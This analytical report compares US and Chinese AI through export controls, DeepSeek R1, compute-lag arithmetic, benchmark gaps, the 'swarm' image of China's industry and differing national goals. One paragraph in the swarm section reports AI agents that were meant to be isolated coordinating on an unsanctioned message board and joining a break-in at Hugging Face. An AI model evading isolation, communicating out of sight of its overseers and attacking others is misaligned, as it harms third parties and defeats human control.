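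There is good evidence that the controls constrain China. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, finds that they keep China's total data-centre compute substantially below America's, and that China's leading developers have repeatedly named compute as a core constraint. Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting compute from foreign cloud providers and distilling American models. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Rhodium Group expects that Washington can close some of these routes. China's ability to match American compute would then depend on building a complete chip industry of its own.

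### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 did more than any other event to shake confidence in the compute lead. DeepSeek, which had grown out of a hedge fund, had released a language model called V3 the month before. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, combined four tests into one score and gave V3 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. R1 was a version of V3 that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering, and anyone could download it.

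DeepSeek used a method it called GRPO to train R1 to reason. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and simple rules score each one, for example by checking whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), explains that this method needs neither labelled data nor a second model to judge the first.

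R1 performed almost as well as the best American models. In February 2025 it scored 1,400 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, while OpenAI's o1 scored 1,405. R1 also cost roughly one-thirtieth as much to use, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1.

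Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January, and Stanford HAI puts the temporary fall in major American technology stocks at over a trillion dollars. Investors feared that if good models needed so little compute, nobody would buy all the chips Nvidia hoped to sell.

Much of the alarm came from one number, about $5.6 million, which many people took to be the cost of R1. It comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure left out its earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. Dylan Patel and other chip analysts estimated that month that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported that teaching V3 to reason had cost a further $294,000.

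These figures can all be right because they measure different things. Someone who already had the chips and knew exactly what to do could have trained V3 for about $5.6 million, but founding DeepSeek and getting to R1 would have cost more. Many people compared the $5.6 million with an American company's yearly budget, which made the difference look hundreds of times larger than it was.

A comparison of training compute is fairer, and it still favours DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier. Elon Musk's company xAI announced Grok 3 a month after R1 and used nearly ninety times as much compute as R1. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, Grok 3 got 138.7 and R1 got 139.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Unlike R1, the Grok 3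 that Epoch AI tested did not reason at length before answering, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of the reasoning method than of the value of compute. The result was still worrying because a good method had made up for a great many chips.

Critics of export controls concluded that efficiency undermines a lead in compute. They argued that if a company with modest resources can come this close, withholding chips holds a rival back less than the government expects, and each new method lowers the value of the leader's stock of chips. Defenders of the controls replied that DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800 chips, which the first version of the rules allowed. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fall just within the 2022 rules, and the US government did not ban its sale to China until October 2023.

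They also answered more generally that efficiency multiplies the benefit of more compute. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10, and somebody publishes a method that makes each unit twice as productive. The leader now has the equivalent of 200 units and the follower 20, so the ratio is still ten to one. With an exponent of 0.05, the follower's loss is 12 percent higher than the leader's both before and after. DeepSeek published its method, so American companies could apply it to many more chips.

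Both arguments are sound, but they concern different goals. Suppose that an ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, requires 20 units. Only the leader had it before the discovery, and both countries have it afterwards. Greater efficiency doesn't change which country leads, but it lets the follower reach any given level of ability sooner. Export controls can therefore help the United States stay ahead even while they fail to keep a particular ability out of China, though American officials have wanted them to do both.

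Companies and investors soon acted on the second argument. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The shock of January 2025 did not stop this growth. The growth is evidence of what buyers believed about the value of chips, but they could be wrong.

R1 also appeared at an unusually good moment for a follower, because reasoning models were only four months old and no company had yet had time to put enormous amounts of compute into the new method. The newsletter Interconnects cites R1 as an example of a Chinese laboratory changing direction faster than many American companies did. By contrast, it attributes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, to steady scaling of known techniques. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01,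 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice that of DeepSeek's V4. Moonshot had thus come close to the frontier by making a bigger model, despite the controls.

### How far behind fewer chips should put a country

The scaling law expresses a follower's disadvantage as a difference in loss, but policymakers usually want it in months. Suppose the follower always has 1/k of the leader's compute. Each year both countries' compute grows by a factor of h, and better methods make each unit of compute g times as productive. Both countries' effective compute, which is the amount multiplied by the productivity, then grows by a factor of gh a year. To reach the leader's present level, the follower has to multiply its effective compute by k. This takes T years, where (gh)^T = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

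T = ln k / ln(gh)

If k is 10 and g and h are both 3, then T is 2.30 divided by 2.20, or about 1.05 years. These inputs are illustrative, but some current estimates are close to them. The spending figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu suggest that a k of 10 is conservative for China's start-ups, though giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance can afford much more. For h, one can use the 3.3-fold growth of the world's total capacity or the growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Both figures are global, so they only approximate growth in either country.

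The value of g is harder to measure. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. It may be higher now that AI does so much of the research. The table shows how much the answer depends on each input.

| Leader's compute as a multiple of follower's (k) | Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Yearly compute growth (h) | Lag in months |
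|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.3 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

A tenfold disadvantage means a lag of about a year on most of these assumptions. The lag grows with the logarithm of k, so a hundredfold disadvantage only doubles it. Even very effective export controls would therefore extend the United States' lead by perhaps another year.

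The formula assumes that both countries' compute grows at the same rate, which export controls are meant to prevent. If the leader's compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the follower's 2.5-fold, k rises by about a third every year. The lag, measured as the time since the leader had as much compute as the follower has now, then grows by about a month and a half a year. Such a small effect would be hard to see in the first few years of a policy, when a single new model can change the measured gap by several months.

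### What the measurements show

The measured gaps are mostly shorter than a year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

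In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October 2026 that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured a gap of four to seven months for an earlier version, GLM-5.2, and six to ten months for the open models of 2025. In May 2026, ten weeks before Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a longer estimate of six to twelve months for the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

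AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as closed models four months older. The other is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI has fewer of these long tests and puts less weight on them. But if the difference is real, a follower can match the leader's individual skills before it can combine them as well, and short tests alone will make it look closer to the leader than it is.

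In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 points on Arena and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. Stanford HAI reports this as a lead of 2.7 percent and concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". The percentage is close to meaningless because Arena's scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores matters. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the lead would shrink to 1.6 percent even though no model had changed. On the usual chess scale, a difference of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. They might well prefer it for its style, and on easy questions two models of very different ability can give equally good answers.

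The figure was still being cited in October 2026, when the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, although it was 0.4 percent in February 2025 by Stanford HAI's figures.

Which country has led depends on the measure. Stanford HAI reports that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top since early 2025. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Epoch's index deserves more trust on this point because it combines many difficult tests, while Stanford's comparison relies on a popularity vote.

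Measuring the gap in months has its own problems, because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the best American model scores 100 from January and a new one scores 120 in July. In August, a Chinese model that scores 100 is seven months behind, but one more point would put it only one month behind. Raschka's method works this way, and so do most of the others. The result also depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release in November and 93 days behind by early December, because 29 days had passed. To reduce such distortions, scaling01 also measures how long each American advance went unmatched, but this can't be done for the newest American models until a Chinese one has caught up.

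A gap in points does not convert into months at a fixed rate either. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, in early 2026. But it also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which are also about eight points apart, so the same gap can be described as four months or as eight months of OpenAI's progress. These figures may differ because the frontier sped up in 2026 or because the open models arrived just after large jumps.

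The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and followers seem to gain more from this than leaders do. Stanford HAI also cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, ranging from 2 percent of the questions in one to 42 percent in another.

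Trends are no more reliable than single readings. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by Jamie Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, takes its date from a chart on which the gap between open and closed models was shrinking towards zero. It also found that the gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. When Raschka published on that date, the gap was three months.

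Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is only a rough way to compare China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December. Counting only open models makes China look slightly further behind than it is, because some of its best models are closed, including the one that led its field on Arena in March. But American companies delay releasing their strongest models, which makes China look closer than it is.

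Even with generous allowances, the measured lag is shorter than compute alone would predict. Zhipu is one of two companies that together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic did, so the formula predicts a lag of at least a year, but Zhipu's model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. For a tenfold disadvantage to produce a lag of three months, effective compute would have to grow 10,000-fold a year, and nobody believes it grows that fast. If g is 3 and h is 3.3, a three-month lag suggests that the follower has more than half the leader's compute, and a seven-month lag suggests about a quarter.

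Part of the explanation is that following takes less compute than leading. AI companies use a lot of compute on experiments, many of which fail, and a company that knows which one succeeded, as DeepSeek did from o1, can skip the rest. Distillation reduces the work further. According to SemiAnalysis, the gap widens when the leaders make an advance, then narrows as the followers copy it before the next one.

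The tenfold figure may also exaggerate the difference in training compute. Anthropic's spending includes compute used to serve customers, not just to train models. Chinese companies may have more compute than their accounts suggest, through rented and smuggled chips. The size of each effect is hard to estimate because companies on both sides publish little about how they use their chips.

Compute still matters. The United States, which has more of it, has stayed ahead on Epoch AI's index since 2023, through R1 and several later scares. But a tenfold advantage in compute seems to give a lead of only roughly three to seven months, and those who defend export controls as a way to preserve a lead should be able to say what the United States would do with that time. AISI identifies one modest use in cybersecurity, where the gap gives defenders a short time to repair their systems before similar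 abilities become available to everyone without safeguards.

### Factories, electricity and customers

Besides the size of models, Chinese and American writers use "scale" to describe a country's manufacturing, where it means making more goods at lower cost, and its use of AI, where it means having more people and companies run it. China's advantages are mainly in these two areas. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 2,027,200 factory robots in China in 2024 and 393,700 in the United States. China produced almost a third of the world's electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States. The same article gives the United States the advantage in cloud computing, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world market, and in finance. In January 2026 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth less than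 Tesla.

Rhodium Group tries to combine all of this in one index. It divides the technology into eight layers: critical raw materials, energy, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, AI models, communication networks, connected devices, and applications. For each layer, it converts market shares into a score from 0 to 4. The firm argues that American policy has concentrated on chips, cloud computing and models, where the United States is strongest, and has neglected magnets, batteries and devices, where China could cut off supplies. It also doubts that the United States can match China's scale alone, so the index compares China with a bloc that includes the G7 countries, South Korea and Taiwan, whose factories account for much of the lead in chips that Americans count as their own.

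Comparing eight layers is better than counting only chips, but adding up the layers can also mislead, because one can't substitute for another. To train a frontier model, a data centre needs both enough chips and enough electricity from the grid. China has the electricity but lacks the chips. Rhodium Group finds that data centres in the United States are straining the grid. Each country's total compute depends on its scarcest input, so an extra power station would add much more compute in Virginia than in Inner Mongolia, and an extra shipment of chips would add more in Shenzhen than in Texas.

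Manufacturing capacity also changes more slowly than AI models do. Users can switch to a better model in a day, but two million factory robots took years to install, and a rival can't acquire them as quickly as software. If AI's largest benefits come from machines that move and make things, a lead of a few months in models may matter less than who builds the machines. But if the benefits come from research that AI does inside a data centre, the robots matter little until that research produces something to build.

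## China described as a swarm

People who call China a swarm mean that many small units work together to achieve something large, although nobody directs them. Measures of scale, by contrast, add up a country's chips, factories and money. The word "swarm" appears most often in writing about Chinese drones and AI systems. Accounts of China's AI industry and essays on Chinese culture describe something similar, usually without using the word.

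Biologists and computer scientists use "swarm" in a strict sense. *Swarm intelligence* (Dorigo and Birattari, 2007) defines its field as the study of systems of many individuals that coordinate through "decentralized control and self-organization". Each individual responds only to its neighbours and immediate surroundings, and these local interactions produce the behaviour of the whole. Ant colonies, the usual example, range from a few animals to millions (Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz, 2007), and the queen gives no orders.

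An ant that has found food leaves a scent trail on its way home, and other ants tend to follow the strongest scent. Suppose equal numbers of ants start on two paths to the same food, one half as long as the other. Ants on the short path make two trips while the others make one, so they lay twice as much scent. If ants choose between trails in proportion to the square of the scent, four out of five will take the short path in the next round (2² against 1²). These ants lay eight times as much scent as the rest, and once the old scent has evaporated, more than 98 percent of the colony takes the short path, although no ant has compared the two. The same mechanism can keep ants on the long path if the short one opens only after the long one has a strong scent.

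### Crowds, drones and sub-agents

China's 2017 AI plan made *qunti zhineng* one of its main research fields. *Qunti* means a group and *zhineng* means intelligence, so the Chinese term has no particular connection with insects. DigiChina's translation renders what appears to be the same term as swarm, mass, collective, group or crowd intelligence, depending on the passage. The plan called for research into how such intelligence emerges and what incentives participants need. It also called for technology to support cooperation "at a national, tens-of-millions scale", based on the internet, mass collaboration and open sharing.

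The planners mostly had human participants in mind. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) had set out many of the plan's ideas a year earlier. Its examples of crowd intelligence on the internet included Wikipedia, Chinese question-and-answer sites, and EyeWire, a Princeton University game in which 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries helped map nerve cells in the retina.

Chinese researchers disagree about how much the term should cover. The strategy study *群体智能及产业集群发展战略研究* (roughly, "Strategic research on collective intelligence and the development of industrial clusters") applies it to both unmanned swarms and open-source software communities. Xiao (2024), in *Four development stages of collective intelligence*, argues that swarm intelligence and crowd intelligence are incompatible as they stand, and places between the two a stage modelled on cooperation among higher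 animals. In this account, simple organisms regulate one another indirectly, higher animals communicate directly, and people cooperate because they share intentions. If an English translation uses "swarm" throughout, readers lose this distinction and may mistake a policy on online collaboration for a policy on drones.

Foreign commentators have written mostly about the drones. RallyPoint's *Swarms at War*, a commentary on Chinese military technology, predicted that high-level plans and extensive funding would give China new abilities in swarm intelligence. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal examined Chinese drone and robot swarms inspired by animal behaviour, according to CSET (2026). The American military also works on swarms. In an exercise at Fort Campbell in late 2021, one operator supervised more than 100 cheap air and land drones (Taipei Times, 2024).

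More recently, AI companies have begun to use "swarm" for groups of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, can run 300 sub-agents in parallel, each doing part of a larger job for another agent. White reports this in *Eight Days in China*, an account of visits to Chinese laboratories that month.

Most such groups do not meet the strict definition because, unlike an ant colony, they have a controller. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in agent systems, describes one of the most widely used designs. A central orchestrator breaks the user's request into smaller goals and assigns them to worker agents. It then monitors their progress and decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test developed at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also measures how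 well a model orchestrates other agents. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) notes that research on groups of language models has concentrated on delegating tasks, whereas a swarm's accuracy comes from combining many independent estimates.

*LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) describes an attempt to build actual swarms with language models. The models made the decisions in new versions of two classic programs, one that imitates a flock of birds and one that imitates ants looking for food. They could reproduce swarm-like behaviour, but the flock took about 300 times as much computing time as the ordinary program, whose rules are simple enough to apply without a language model.

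Rahman and colleagues used software that OpenAI had named Swarm. American companies have also run some of the largest groups of agents, which makes it hard to regard agent swarms as a Chinese speciality. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system, a claim CNN examined in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). These numbers are not directly comparable with those for Kimi K2.6, because the American examples were special research projects and Kimi K2.6 is a model anyone can download.

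The best example of agents coordinating without a controller is also American. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. The evaluator METR found that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Messages on a shared board can work much like the scent ants leave, since each agent reacts to what earlier ones left behind. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, called the break-in an "AI agent swarm attack" in an article about America's lead over China.

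### An industry of many laboratories

People who apply the swarm image to industry contrast many Chinese laboratories, which publish their models, copy one another and compete hard, with a few American giants that keep their models closed. No one writer can be credited with this contrast, and people who describe the industry in detail tend to prefer other images. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, compares the industry to a brawl. In 2018 the Taiwanese entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee wrote of "an army of tinkerers" who apply other people's breakthroughs.

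There is plenty of evidence for the openness. Between 20 and 24 April 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba, Xiaomi, Ant Group and DeepSeek each released an open model. White, who works for the Linux Foundation and so has a professional interest in open software, found that the laboratories treated open release as normal and mainly discussed which parts to publish and when. All of them praised DeepSeek's methods, and many had adopted its GRPO technique for training models to reason. This resembles the ants' scent trail. One laboratory publishes a model, and others download it, see what works and build on it in their next models, without anyone planning the sequence.

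*China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, from the newsletter Interconnect (not Interconnects), contrasts this with the United States. It cites Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who says the leading American laboratories are all doing more or less the same thing in isolation. Discoveries pass between them mainly when key people change jobs, and each company pays for its own infrastructure. Six large American companies were expected to spend $365 billion on AI data centres in 2025, and the article speculates that a good part of this was redundant. But data centres that serve different customers are not redundant just because their owners do similar research.

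Whether many laboratories are better than a few depends on how different they are. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of making an important discovery in a given year, and each tries something different. With four laboratories, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. With ten it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, and if the successful laboratory publishes, the others can use the discovery too. But if all ten copy the same approach, and it works either for everyone or for no one, the chance is only 10 percent. Copying spreads a good idea quickly, but it can also keep everyone on a slower approach. Ten laboratories also have to share the available chips, which matters a great deal in a country short of them. Having ten doesn't help if a discovery takes more compute than any one of them has.

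China does seem to have some variety in its approaches to AI. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* finds that Americans largely agree bigger language models lead to AGI, while some Chinese developers expect more from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. Still, the five laboratories that released models in that April week were all working on language models, and many had learned from the same source.

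Chinese AI companies compete intensely despite their openness. DeepSeek released R1 a week before Chinese New Year in 2025. According to Interconnect, Alibaba's AI team cancelled its holiday travel, slept at the office and released a competing model on 28 January, the eve of the festival. Lin calls the wider pattern *neijuan*, or involution, which is competition so intense that it exhausts everyone and benefits few. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro by 75 percent. Companies also recruit one another's researchers instead of training new ones. White heard of two teams in the same company that worked on the same problem and refused to share intermediate results before an internal demonstration.

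The size of the swarm is easy to exaggerate. Lin cites a figure of 5,100 AI firms in China, but few of them train large models, and price wars have driven out many of the middle-sized ones. White's tour of the leading laboratories covered nine. Of the five companies that released open models that April, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Ant Group are giants. ByteDance has mostly kept its best work closed, while Meta, an American giant, published its Llama models for years. Still, China's success in open models does not depend on one company. Graylin notes that four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's users often want cheap models, so this is weak evidence about the whole market.

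The open part of this system also extends beyond China. American companies build on Chinese models. The Chinese researchers White met read X every day to follow American laboratories' work, although the government blocks the site, and they use Hugging Face for American models and data. Open weights may help Chinese companies win foreign markets, but they also give foreign rivals the same methods that other Chinese laboratories get.

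### Who directs Chinese AI

A swarm has no central controller, but China has a government with a national plan. One principle of the 2017 plan was to use the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", but another, headed "Market-Dominant", left technical choices to companies.

American Affairs describes how the central government now steers the industry. A national AI fund started with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, and a province that wants a share usually has to add its own money. Local officials win promotion by producing visible results in fields the central government has chosen, so they compete for companies and copy policies that worked elsewhere. In December 2023, the national planning agency, the NDRC, encouraged cities to issue vouchers for renting compute. The vouchers typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost and are worth $140,000 to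 $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered vouchers worth up to $1.1 million each. In Beijing, vouchers cover 40 percent of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30 percent of the cost of foreign compute.

The parts of the country have come to play different roles.

| Place | Part in the AI industry |
|---|---|
| Beijing | Leading universities, government, and companies including Baidu, Moonshot and Zhipu |
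| Hangzhou | DeepSeek, Alibaba and the robot maker Unitree |
| Shanghai | Local AI regulation that other cities copy, and a national centre for humanoid robots |
| Shenzhen | Manufacturing, with more than 57,000 robotics-related businesses |
| Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Electricity, land and data centres for the coastal cities |

Some of this specialisation came from local choices, but the last row owes much to central planning. In 2022 the NDRC launched a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", with eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. It sends computing work from the crowded coast to western provinces with cheap power, so that a start-up in Shanghai can train a model in Inner Mongolia. An ant colony also divides up work, but without a central plan.

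The government encourages openness too. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council*, a translation of the "AI+" policy for 2025 to 2035, stresses the value of a flourishing open-source ecosystem. Hangzhou pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open. That is about $137,000, or 2.5 percent of the $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek V3's final training run. A payment this small is unlikely to be why anyone gives away a large model. A better explanation, from Interconnect, is that most Chinese laboratories were behind when ChatGPT appeared, and publishing models is a well-known way to catch up and weaken a leader's advantage. Ties to universities, where sharing research is normal, strengthened the habit.

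Beijing's power is clearest when it forbids something. On 27 April 2026, during White's visit, the NDRC ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up it had bought for $2–3 billion. By then Manus's Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore, its engineers had joined Meta, and its investors had been paid. Three days earlier, the NDRC had privately told Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun not to take American investment without approval. *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026) describes this kind of control as China's main advantage. Gardels argues that authority in the West has become too scattered to restrain powerful AI, while the Communist Party can act and expects AI to conform to its ideology.

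Lin concludes almost the opposite, that market forces drive China's AI as much as the state does and that Beijing struggles to make the industry coherent. More than thirty provincial governments support rival companies, sometimes against national priorities. Anhui province's AI plan cites competition with other regions, rather than instructions from Beijing, as the reason for its investments.

Both can be right, because stopping a sale is much easier than deciding which laboratory will make the next advance. The pattern is older than language models. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, recounts that a group of engineers founded Stone Emerging Industries, China's first private computer company, in 1984. Stone quickly overtook state-led efforts to write software for typing Chinese characters. The state had not planned Stone's success, but the company needed it as a market, and its first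 customers were ministries and state enterprises.

China's AI industry has swarm-like features within limits that the government sets and can change. The lack of a controller is a poor way to distinguish it from the American industry, which is more swarm-like by that measure. The United States has no national system for directing compute and does not promote governors for attracting AI companies. China's industry differs mainly in that its laboratories publish more of what they make, and companies could reverse that if they took the lead or if Beijing decided that open models gave too much away.

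### The person as part of a network

Some writers look for the explanation in Chinese culture. Dreyer (2026), in *Whose AI Will Rule The World?*, an essay in the magazine Noema, begins with the oracle bones of about 3,500 years ago, on which diviners scratched the earliest Chinese writing. The character *wen*, which came to mean writing, culture and civilisation, originally meant interlocking patterns. Dreyer sees Chinese civilisation as a huge map of such patterns and thinks this makes it well suited to digital networks. In this view, the idea that an individual belongs to "a larger network of thought and action" passes easily into the digital age, and the neural network fulfils a way of thinking based on arranging concepts visually. Dreyer uses the word "network", but the picture is close to a swarm because the individual matters mainly as part of the whole.

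White makes a similar but more modest observation that Chinese laboratories tend to celebrate the team or the model, while American ones celebrate individual researchers. This first-hand account is useful, but eight days of meetings with hosts is a small sample, and White also saw the rivalry inside companies.

Culture of this kind explains little about AI. The Chinese script is thousands of years old, while the habit of publishing large language models is only a few years old, and something that stayed the same can't explain why laboratories changed their behaviour. Japan also writes with Chinese characters but has no comparable industry. As Interconnect points out, Meta published Llama when it was behind its competitors, so an American company in a similar position did the same without that culture. ByteDance has the culture but mostly did not publish its models. Dreyer's essay is more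 convincing as an account of why many Chinese people might feel at home with AI, but supporting that would take evidence of what they think, which the history of a character doesn't provide.

Bequelin explains China's approach through its more recent history. Science helped rescue the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse, and under Deng Xiaoping it became the main engine of development. Over four decades the economy grew about a hundredfold, so most people have seen technology improve their lives. Bequelin also describes a government that tolerates much private activity but stops any form of independent organising. This fits poorly with the description of China as a swarm, because a swarm organises itself and Chinese citizens are not allowed to do so in politics. Censorship and policing may partly explain what looks from outside like a natural tendency to act together.

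The image also has an unpleasant history. In 1957 the French journalist Robert Guillain's book on Mao's China appeared in English as *The Blue Ants*, after the blue clothes that everyone seemed to wear. Worker ants are interchangeable, so a writer who pictures a people as ants has little reason to ask what individuals want. At worst, this encourages suspicion of anyone of Chinese descent, wherever they live. It also leads to bad analysis of the AI industry. DeepSeek, for example, began because Liang Wenfeng, who had made a fortune in quantitative trading, wanted to build something new, and its staff voted on its name.

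## The view that the two countries pursue different goals

Many analysts believe that the United States and China want different things from AI. In this view, the United States is trying to build the most capable model, and AGI if possible, while China is trying to put AI to use in factories, offices, phones and public services. Each country could then succeed or fail at its own goal regardless of what the other did. The share of companies that use AI would be a better sign of who is ahead than how many months separate the two countries' best models.

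### One race or several

The best-known version of this argument is *The Myth of the AI Race*, which Colin Kahl, a Stanford political scientist and former Pentagon policy chief, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. Kahl divides the contest into four areas: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards other countries adopt, and AI in physical systems such as robots, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one area does not guarantee a lead in another. By his figures, American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent, but he thinks China could still lead in cheap models for foreign markets and in AI in physical systems. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country ahead in different areas, and thinks Trump's decision to sell H200 chips to China makes this more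 likely.

Despite his title, Kahl still thinks the countries are racing for some things. In July 2025, Kahl and Mitre had counted at least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and to bring it into the economy. Someone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage could accept the whole list and still argue that the race to innovate matters far more than the rest, because its winner would soon win the others.

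Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese companies pursue efficiency, adoption and physical integration instead of AGI. Much of the efficiency comes from engineering techniques such as quantisation, which stores a model's parameters as less precise numbers. If each parameter takes 8 bits instead of 16, the model needs about half as much memory and can run on cheaper machines. As an example of physical integration, Chan describes a phone by ByteDance and ZTE whose AI assistant can operate other apps on its own, although such phones have had trouble getting access to major apps like WeChat.

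Adoption and physical integration are different goals from building the best model, but efficiency serves that goal, since a company short of chips needs efficient methods to get near the frontier.

In the Stimson Center article, Lisa Klaassen and Broderick McDonald argue for deployment and public trust. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. They also list Chinese successes, including 18 fully automated port terminals and the use of DeepSeek's models in 260 hospitals. Some of their examples are weaker than they look. They credit Tsinghua University's "Agent Hospital" with treating thousands of patients a day at 93 percent accuracy, but it began as a simulation in which the patients were also AI programs.

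Huang Ping, who teaches public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, makes the argument from the Chinese side. In an essay of September 2025, translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang writes that China is weak at inventing something new (going "from 0 to 1") and strong at improving an invention and selling it on a huge scale (going "from 1 to 10"). He connects this to the British historian Joseph Needham's question of why modern science arose in the West when China had long been better at applying knowledge to practical needs. Huang's answer, taken from the philosopher Wu Guosheng, is that Chinese scholars valued useful learning over knowledge for its own sake.

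Huang therefore argues that China should not spend too much on basic research, because nobody can keep the results from it anyway. He thinks the government should leave technical choices to companies and act as a customer, buying AI for hospitals, schools, transport and state-owned industries. Huang writes that America's goal is to win, but that for China "not losing" would amount to a victory.

Huang considers the stakes high. He expects AI to become the "operating system" of society, believes that whoever first takes the commanding heights may write the rules for the digital economy, and describes the competition as one "counted in days". He recommends a different way of competing. Because he is an academic rather than an official, his essay shows that educated Chinese people discuss this strategy, but not that Beijing has adopted it.

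### Invention and diffusion

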